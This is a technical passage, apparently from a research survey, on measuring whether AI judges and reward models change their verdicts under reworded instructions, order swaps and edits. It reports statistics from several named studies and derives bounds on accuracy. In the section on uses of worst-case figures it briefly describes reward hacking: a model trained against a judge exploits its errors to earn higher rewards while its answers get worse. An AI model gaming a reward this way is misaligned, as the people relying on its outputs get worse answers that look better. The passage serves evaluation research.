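A low average flip rate doesn't rule out a rewording that flips the verdict. If the paraphrasing model produces such a rewording once in 10,000 attempts, 300 samples will miss it 97% of the time. No sample, however large, will include a wording that the model never produces.

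Testing many items doesn't make up for having few rewordings. Five rewordings of a judge's instructions, tried on 300 items, give 1,500 comparisons but only five draws from the possible rewordings. If none of the five flips a verdict, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 45% of rewordings from the same source would flip the verdict on at least one of these items.

A tester can instead give each of 300 randomly chosen items its own random rewording. If none flip, the tester can put an upper bound of about 1% on the mean flip rate across items. Because this bounds only the average, one item in a hundred could still flip under every rewording.

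### Why a search needs its own noise control

Someone looking for the worst rewording tries many and keeps any that changes the verdict. This also collects noise. If a judge has a 5% chance of changing its verdict on each rerun, 20 reruns of the identical prompt produce at least one change with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

A tester who tries 20 rewordings per item and finds at least one flip on 64% of items may have found only noise. Subtracting the 5% flip rate for a single repeat of the original prompt would then leave a false excess of 59 points. For a fair comparison, the tester has to rerun the original prompt 20 times per item and count the items that flip at least once.

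*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives real figures for such a control. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed baseline on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, repeating each comparison for a total of ten runs with identical input and a temperature of zero. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average, but the verdict changed at least once across the ten runs for 12.5% of comparisons. If a tester had replaced the nine reruns with nine rewordings that had no effect on the judge, the any-flip rate would still have been about 12.5%.

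This background depends heavily on the judge. Ayyagari gives each judge's mean rate and the rate at which runs disagree on the comparisons that ever change. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of comparisons that change at least once in ten runs. That share is about 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard, and 24% for Sonnet on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. An any-flip rate of 10% would therefore be strong evidence that Haiku is sensitive to wording, but no evidence that Sonnet is.

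These shares have to be measured because the simple formula assumes all items are equally noisy. If they were, Gemini's mean rate of 4.9% would imply changes on 23% of comparisons, almost twice the real figure. The noise is concentrated in a minority of items, probably the closest ones, where two runs disagree about 40% of the time. A long search will find a "flip" on nearly all of these items, whatever rewordings it uses.

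Taking the majority verdict of three runs for each wording helps with items that are only slightly noisy. It reduces a 5% chance of a changed verdict to 0.7%, and the chance of a false discovery in 20 attempts from 64% to 14%. It does little for an item on which the judge's verdict is nearly random. For such an item, the tester has to run both wordings many times and compare how often each verdict occurs. These should be new runs, because the original run was singled out for its unusual verdict.

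de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, build a noise check into their list of transformations by including an "identity" transformation that returns the problem unchanged. They report average changes, for which one such run per problem is a reasonable baseline. A worst-case figure over seven other transformations would need seven identity runs.

### The worst-prompt study of 2024

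*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) made the worst case its main result. The study tested question-answering models rather than judges. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small version of AlpacaEval, and people reviewed and revised every one. Seven models then answered all eleven wordings. GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer by estimating the probability that it was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own reference answer. A model's worst-case score was its lowest score on each query, averaged over all queries.

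| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst wording per query | Best wording per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the worst and best wordings is 45 points. The original and average columns are too close together to show how much wording matters.

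The gap between the worst and best columns mostly reflects the standard deviation and is not evidence of a few unusually bad prompts. Llama's scores on a single query had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. With that spread, the lowest and highest of eleven random draws from a bell curve would be about 50 points apart.

The gap also doesn't show how much of the spread comes from wording. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and GPT-4 Turbo may score the same answer differently. The results table doesn't include eleven runs of the original prompt for comparison, so readers can't separate these effects from the effect of wording.

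Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which prompt would be worst from the probability the model assigned to the prompt's text and from the model's internal activity. Neither worked well, and they conclude that there is no easy way to identify a bad prompt. Most existing methods for improving worst-case performance did little, though one based on voting made performance more stable. Their conclusion may be right, but the results would look much the same if much of the variation were noise, which nobody can predict from the prompt and which voting reduces.

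### What later studies report

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines worst-wording accuracy as this report does, again for models that answer questions. A question counts as reliably solved only if the model answers it correctly in every wording. The study tested thirteen models on questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the question.

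Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, but individual answers changed much more often than that suggests. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy with the original wording as with a majority vote over the wordings. Yet on 23% of questions, the result (correct, incorrect or missing) differed between the two, and these differences cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

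The share of questions with conflicting results also limits worst-wording accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the limits are:

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average over wordings | Questions with conflicting results | Worst-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.0% | at most 85.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 20.8% | at most 79.2% |
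| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.9% | 80.0% | 28.4% | at most 71.6% |

Faghih and colleagues attribute the variation to wording because they used deterministic decoding (a temperature of zero). Ayyagari's reruns show that this setting doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, at least for cloud-hosted models, so some of the conflicts may be noise. Some may also come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with the automatic filter 92% to 98% of the time, and a single bad paraphrase is enough to make a question fail.

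Scoring errors build up in the same way, since each extra wording is another chance to mark a right answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions per dataset, each asked with 12 prompt templates. It found a notably high share of questions on which the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. A high share means a low any-change rate, which suggests that answering models can be fairly stable when the grading is careful.

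There is less evidence for judges. JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, used only two wordings per item, so its results describe an average rewording, not the worst of many. Subasic and colleagues used five wordings and found an any-change rate of 68% for yes/no tasks and 86% for tasks with more grades. Noise probably explains only a small part of these rates.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closest to this for reward models. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a request that it fits best. Every request is worded three ways, and a scorer counts as consistent only if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. Zhou and Li tested dedicated reward models and also language models that either ranked all four responses at once or scored them one by one.

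| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Same ranking under all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one by one | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one by one | 52.5% | 42.3% |

The top two scorers are equally accurate on average, but rewording the request changes the reward model's ranking on 42% of items and Qwen's on 84%.

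The measure is very strict, though. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, and swapping the two worst counts as a change even if the winner stays the same. The main results also don't include repeated runs of an identical prompt, so part of the gap between reward models and language models could be noise. A language model that writes out a ranking may vary more between runs than a reward model, which calculates its score without writing text and should vary little.

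No study of AI judges seems to have published worst-wording accuracy under ordinary rewordings, which is the judge's accuracy when each item is given the wording on which the judge does worst. Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lost under each of 28 transformations, but their results show only the worst transformation overall, not the worst one for each item. A first estimate for judges would take little work, since anyone could use the labels and public replies from JudgeSense to count how often a judge is right under both wordings.

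### Whether hard wordings transfer between judges

Weng and colleagues conclude that different models fail on different policy wordings, which suggests that testers can't collect one list of troublesome rewordings and reuse it for every judge. They compared which records each pair of judges had flipped, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of records both judges flipped divided by the number at least one of them flipped. The index was below 0.20 for every pair and below 0.05 for two pairs.

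Judges can have something in common even when the index is low. If two judges each flip 20% of records independently, the index will be about 0.11, and if each flips 10%, it will be about 0.05. Some of the pairs may therefore overlap more than they would by chance. Noise also flips different records for each judge, which lowers the index even if wording affects the judges in the same way.

The index also compares records rather than kinds of rewrite. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive of the equivalent rewrites for three of the four small judges, so a list of kinds of rewording to try may transfer better than a list of specific cases that fooled another judge.

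The 2024 study reached a similar conclusion about answering models, but its measures also need to be compared with chance. All three Llama models had the same worst wording on 2% of queries, compared with the 0.8% expected by chance with eleven wordings. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13% of queries, compared with 9% expected by chance. The overlap across all seven models was close to zero, but this is uninformative because seven models would all pick the same wording by chance on less than one in a million queries.

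Cao and colleagues also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. They found moderate agreement within model families and much less across all models. But $W$ depends on the number of models. Without any real agreement, it averages 0.5 for two models and 0.14 for seven. For $m$ models, the average correlation between two rankings is

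$$\bar r = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

| Models | Number | $W$ | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.548 | 0.10 |
| Llama family | 3 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

After the conversion, models in the same family agree barely more than models across the whole group. A wording that is bad for one of these models is only slightly more likely to be bad for another, even within a family.

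A tester who switches to a new judge should therefore run the old list of rewordings and also draw new ones. A new judge that passes the wordings the previous judge failed may have different weak points.

### Which figure suits which use

The mean flip rate suits neutral benchmark scoring, where nobody chooses the wording or the answers to exploit the judge and scattered changes largely average out. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, but the sets of the top one, three and five models stayed the same in all ten runs. These sets may change when the judge is noisier or the models are closely matched. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

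The worst-rewording flip rate is more useful than the average when several teams will each write their own version of a judging prompt, because one of them may write the bad version. The any-flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changed under at least one wording, matters when individual verdicts have consequences. Those items should go to a person for review.

Worst-case figures matter most when developers optimise a model against the judge. Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can exploit any error in the reward model, earning higher rewards while its answers get worse. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers has a similar effect, even when the judge's average error rate is low. Suppose a judge badly overrates 1% of answers because of how they are worded. Among 64 independent answers to a question, the chance that at least one is overrated is $1-0.99^{64}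 = 47\%$, and that answer will probably be chosen.

In this setting, the wording of the answers matters more than the wording of the instructions, which usually stay fixed during training. People can also deliberately search for inputs that change a verdict, and a low flip rate on random rewordings is weak evidence of how a judge would respond to such inputs.

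## Checking invariance scores against human labels

A tester can measure a flip rate without gold labels, but most readers want to know whether the judge is right. For a yes/no verdict or a choice between two answers, the flip rate sets only a loose upper limit on the judge's accuracy, so researchers have also compared consistency scores with human labels.

### The accuracy range behind a flip rate

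Suppose every item has one right answer, the judge has two possible verdicts, and the transformation leaves the right answer unchanged. The tester runs the judge on the original and the transformed version of each item. If the verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If it does not flip, both are right or both are wrong. Let $f$ be the flip rate and $c$ the share of unflipped items on which the judge is right. Averaged over the two runs,

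$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,c.$$

Without labels, $c$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$\frac{f}{2} \le \text{accuracy} \le 1-\frac{f}{2}.$$

When a judge flips on an item, one of its two verdicts is wrong, so its error rate is at least half its flip rate. If a judge gives two verdicts on each of 100 items and flips on 20 of them, the flipped items contribute 20 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones. The other 160 could all be right, for an accuracy of 90%, or all wrong, for an accuracy of 10%. A judge that never flips could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

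These limits apply to the judge's average accuracy over the two runs. Its accuracy on the original items alone could be 100% if all 20 errors were on the transformed items.

The same argument applies to two judges that see the same question. In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges' runs matched their own majority verdicts 86% of the time, but the judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was wrong (assuming one answer was better), and repeating either judge's prompt could not have revealed this.

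Allowing "tie" as a third verdict raises the upper limit on errors. When a judge's two verdicts differ, at least one is still wrong, but now both can be, as when the judge moves from A to a tie and the right answer is B. In the example, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. If the tester gives half credit for a tie, a move from a tie to the right answer loses only half a point over two verdicts, so the minimum error rate falls to a quarter of the flip rate, or 5%.

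For graded scores, the size of the change matters. If a judge gives scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the right score is $g$, then

$$|s_1-g|+|s_2-g| \ge |s_1-s_2|,$$

so the average error is at least half the average change. When Li, Dou and colleagues replaced the numbers of a scale with letters, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.21 points on average, which proves an average error of only about 0.1 points. If the tester accepts any score within one point of the right one, a move from 3 to 5 proves nothing, because both are acceptable when the right score is 4. Only a change of three points or more would prove an error.

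Invalid transformations also lower the minimum error rate, because both verdicts in a flipped pair may then be right. Cho and colleagues found that 62% of flips were real faults. At that rate, about 12 of 20 flips would be real faults, and the minimum error rate would fall from 10% to 6%.

### How loose the limit is in practice

*Reliability without Validity* measured accuracy and order-swap flip rates for 17 judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 comparisons have objectively correct answers. The table shows seven of these judges. Its last column gives $c$, calculated from the accuracy formula.

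| Judge | Flip rate | Error the flips prove | Error against labels | Implied accuracy on unflipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 18.8% | 85% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 74% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% | 11.4% | 19.6% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% | 73% |

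The last column is approximate because the accuracy figures exclude ties and come from separate runs. Still, flips clearly reveal only some of each judge's errors. GPT-5.4-mini flips slightly less often than GLM-5 but makes about 50% more errors, because more of its stable verdicts are wrong.

The flip rate is a good guide to which judges are better. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation between a low flip rate and high accuracy is 0.89 on JudgeBench and 0.84 on MT-Bench. Consistency on identical prompts is much less informative, with a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of any judge but had the lowest accuracy.

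Part of the high correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that is right 96% of the time can flip on at most 8% of pairs, so the best judges must have low flip rates. The correlation is also weaker among judges of similar quality. It is 0.63 among the 11 judges that flipped on 10% to 23% of JudgeBench pairs.

### SAGE's case for consistency as evidence

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* makes the strongest case for evaluating judges without labels. It introduces SAGE (distinct from SANE), which has 650 questions with six answers each. For every question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. A full run takes 19,500 calls and can cost under $7.

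SAGE computes two measures from these verdicts. The local one, "intra-pair instability", is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped, counting a tie in only one order as a change. The global one, "weak total order violation", is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x in both orders, these pairs add nothing to the local measure, but no ranking fits all three preferences, so both verdicts on at least one pair have to change.

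The paper compared these measures with error rates on two labelled benchmarks. One was the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct response with a wrong one that looks attractive. The other used RewardBench 2 labels for 599 of SAGE's own questions. The rank correlations were:

| SAGE measure | Errors on LLMBar | Errors on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| Global | 0.791 | 0.879 |

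The two rows are nearly the same result because the global score mostly counts order flips. Every pair that fails the order swap needs at least one changed verdict, so the global score must be at least 15 times the local one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy version, 15 times the local score of 0.072 is 1.08, and the global score is 1.09. Order inconsistency accounts for at least 89% of the global score for every judge on both versions, so circular preferences add little.

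The correlations come from 13 judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few judges, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The wide range of ability raises the correlation, since a much stronger model will usually be both more consistent and more accurate. The results are therefore good evidence that SAGE distinguishes weak judges from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes between two strong judges.

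The choice of consistency measure can also change the ranking. SAGE had the judges score each answer separately and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. On the easy version, GPT-5-Chat did best at 78%, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 69%. On local instability, Gemini came first, GPT-5-Chat seventh and GPT-4o-mini eleventh.

The paper argues that the global score is a lower bound on a judge's errors, which is correct if the right preferences form a ranking. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to change 4.1 of its 30 verdicts on average, so at least 14% of them were wrong. But a judge that declares every pair a tie, or one that always ranks answers by length, gets a perfect score on both measures.

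SAGE's correlations compare different judges, so they do not show that making one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. Having the judge write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair improved consistency, reducing the local score by 16% and the global score by 11%, but only labels could show whether accuracy improved too. The two do not always improve together. On JudgeBench, permutation-aware training made Qwen3-32B slightly more consistent but less accurate than ordinary training did.

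### The FaithBench ranking experiment

Ludwick and Hsiao tested whether SANE, which writes tests for each judge's criterion, ranks judges the same way human labels do. They had eleven models score how faithful summaries were to their sources. They left out Claude Opus 5, which had written the tests, and GPT-5.2, which had validated them.

The human labels came from 777 examples in FaithBench, a benchmark of faithful and unfaithful summaries. For each model, Ludwick and Hsiao calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen faithful example above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A perfect judge gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. They ranked the models by AUROC and by the share of tests they passed in each suite.

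| Test suite | Valid test cases | Rank correlation with FaithBench | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 165 | 0.852 | 0.0015 |
| Judge Reliability Harness | 55 | 0.100 | 0.771 |

Judges of very different quality had similarly high pass rates on the harness. Their pass rates on SANE covered a range almost three times as wide. A test that nearly every judge passes can still reveal a serious fault in the few that fail, but it cannot rank the rest.

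The low correlation for the harness is weak evidence that its tests are unrelated to accuracy. With eleven models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The harness also has 55 cases, so one more failure lowers a pass rate by almost two percentage points. The interval for SANE runs from about 0.5 to 0.96, so a positive relationship is fairly certain, but it could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

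Neither correlation reflects invariance alone, because both suites also contain directional tests, such as SANE's added insults and the harness's inverted answers. Some of these tests check whether a judge notices a relevant change, which is close to what FaithBench measures, and they may well account for most of SANE's success. Ludwick and Hsiao do not report pass rates by type of test. Recomputing the correlation for the invariance tests alone would show how much they contribute.

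### When the right verdict reverses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite of invariance: whether a judge's verdict changes when it should. The team took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. Mistral-7B wrote one response intended to meet the criterion and another intended to violate it, and the team inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, then judged each response separately. The correct verdicts were to accept the first and reject the second.

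| Verdicts | Pairs | Share | Right verdicts per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the good response | 186 | 37.7% | 2 |
| Accepts both | 107 | 21.7% | 1 |
| Rejects both | 112 | 22.7% | 1 |
| Accepts only the bad response | 88 | 17.8% | 0 |

Only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs produced the right change. The paper's text gives "stickiness", the share of pairs with no change, as 39.6%, but the counts give $(107+112)/493 = 44.4\%$, which makes the shares add up to 100%. The 39.6% probably comes from adding the wrong rows, since the judge accepted the bad response in $107+88 = 195$ pairs, or 39.6% of 493.

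Qwen's verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each response. This figure is different from Qwen's accuracy on single verdicts, which was 60% (591 of 986), compared with 50% for the coin. That accuracy is poor, but some of the responses may not have met or violated their criterion as intended. The settings also allowed random variation between runs, and the team did not repeat the prompts.

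In a second experiment, the team kept the response and reversed the criterion. Qwen's verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of responses by Gemma and 32.2% of responses by Llama. In most of the other cases, Qwen answered that the response met neither version. This was sometimes correct. For example, a response that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it. The team checked that each reversed criterion had the opposite meaning, but a fair test also requires the response to meet exactly one of the two criteria.

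Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts using the criterion but not the response. Averaged over accepted and rejected cases, it was right 80% to 88% of the time. A good judge's verdicts could also be somewhat predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The first experiment is better evidence of a fault, since the criterion stays the same within each pair.

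### Constant verdicts and other trivial judges

Paraphrase consistency cannot detect a judge that gives every item the same verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept this because they treat accuracy as a separate question. Different tests detect different trivial judges. The last column of the table refers to edits that should reverse the verdict, such as turning a correct answer into an incorrect one.

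| Judge | Order swap | Reworded instructions | Edits that reverse the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | Fails every pair | Passes | Fails |
| Always declares a tie | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Always says yes | Does not apply | Passes | Fails |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Passes | Depends on how the edit changes length |
| Tosses a coin | Fails half the time | Fails half the time | Fails three quarters of the time |

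Swapping the order of the two answers exposes a judge that always picks A, because the correct letter changes with the order. Pointwise judging has no equivalent swap, so a judge that always says yes passes every paraphrase test. Counting how often each verdict occurs is an easy first check, but a judge that says yes to nearly everything may be right if nearly all the answers are good.

A tester can check a yes/no judge without gold labels by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, so that the correct answer reverses between them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open models such pairs. In one pair, the first claim is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the second is that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so a model that always says yes fails every pair.

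A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot be used to determine how often two models both reverse a pair in this way, because swapping which claim is true would make the models' right answers wrong without changing any verdict. In their worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check detects those 6 errors but misses the other 4.

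In experiments, the check exposed between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The models tended to answer yes too often, which produced many contradictions. Raising the threshold for a yes removed this tendency, but the check then exposed only 30% to 78% of the shared errors that remained.

### Ranking judges and certifying one

A test that ranks judges only has to put better judges above worse ones most of the time. Certifying a judge requires showing that its error rate is low enough for a particular use, which a high rank does not establish. The faithfulness judge that Ludwick and Hsiao used for their fault-finding tests had an AUROC of 0.71 on FaithBench. If it were the best judge available, a perfect ranking would put it first, but it would still score an unfaithful summary above a faithful one in about 29% of random pairs.

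If a team needs a judge that is right at least 90% of the time on JudgeBench, it can reject any judge with a flip rate above 20%, because that implies an error rate above 10%. This test rejects five of the 17 judges. According to the labels, 14 fall short of 90%, so the test misses nine unsuitable judges. It also can't confirm that a judge is suitable, since a judge with a flip rate of zero could have any accuracy.

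Certification therefore needs labels, but the flip test can reduce how many. For two-way verdicts, the tester already knows that each flipped item contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so only the unflipped items need labels. If 20 of 100 items flip and the judge is right on 36 of 40 randomly chosen unflipped ones, its estimated accuracy is

$$0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.90 = 82\%.$$

A sample of 40 still leaves considerable uncertainty. Even if a judge makes no errors, a tester needs at least 29 randomly chosen items from a group to show with 95% confidence that the judge is right on more than 90% of that group. The calculation is the same as for rewordings without a flip.

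The labels must also cover the criterion that the judge will apply. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three AI judges with human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three matched the human labels 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning occurred. But when they scored the quality of the reasoning, the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores. The judges were consistent, but their scores were more similar to one another's than to the annotators'.

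Human labels can be too noisy to validate a judge on close comparisons. SAGE gave 50 questions to 20 graduate-level annotators and had different people judge the two orders of each pair. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed on 25.0% of the hard pairs. The human figure measures disagreement between people, while Gemini's measures disagreement with itself, so the lower rate does not show that Gemini is more reliable than a person. If every hard pair has one right verdict, each human conflict includes at least one wrong verdict, which means at least a sixth of the human verdicts on hard pairs were wrong. Single labels of that quality are too inaccurate to establish that a judge is right 90% of the time.
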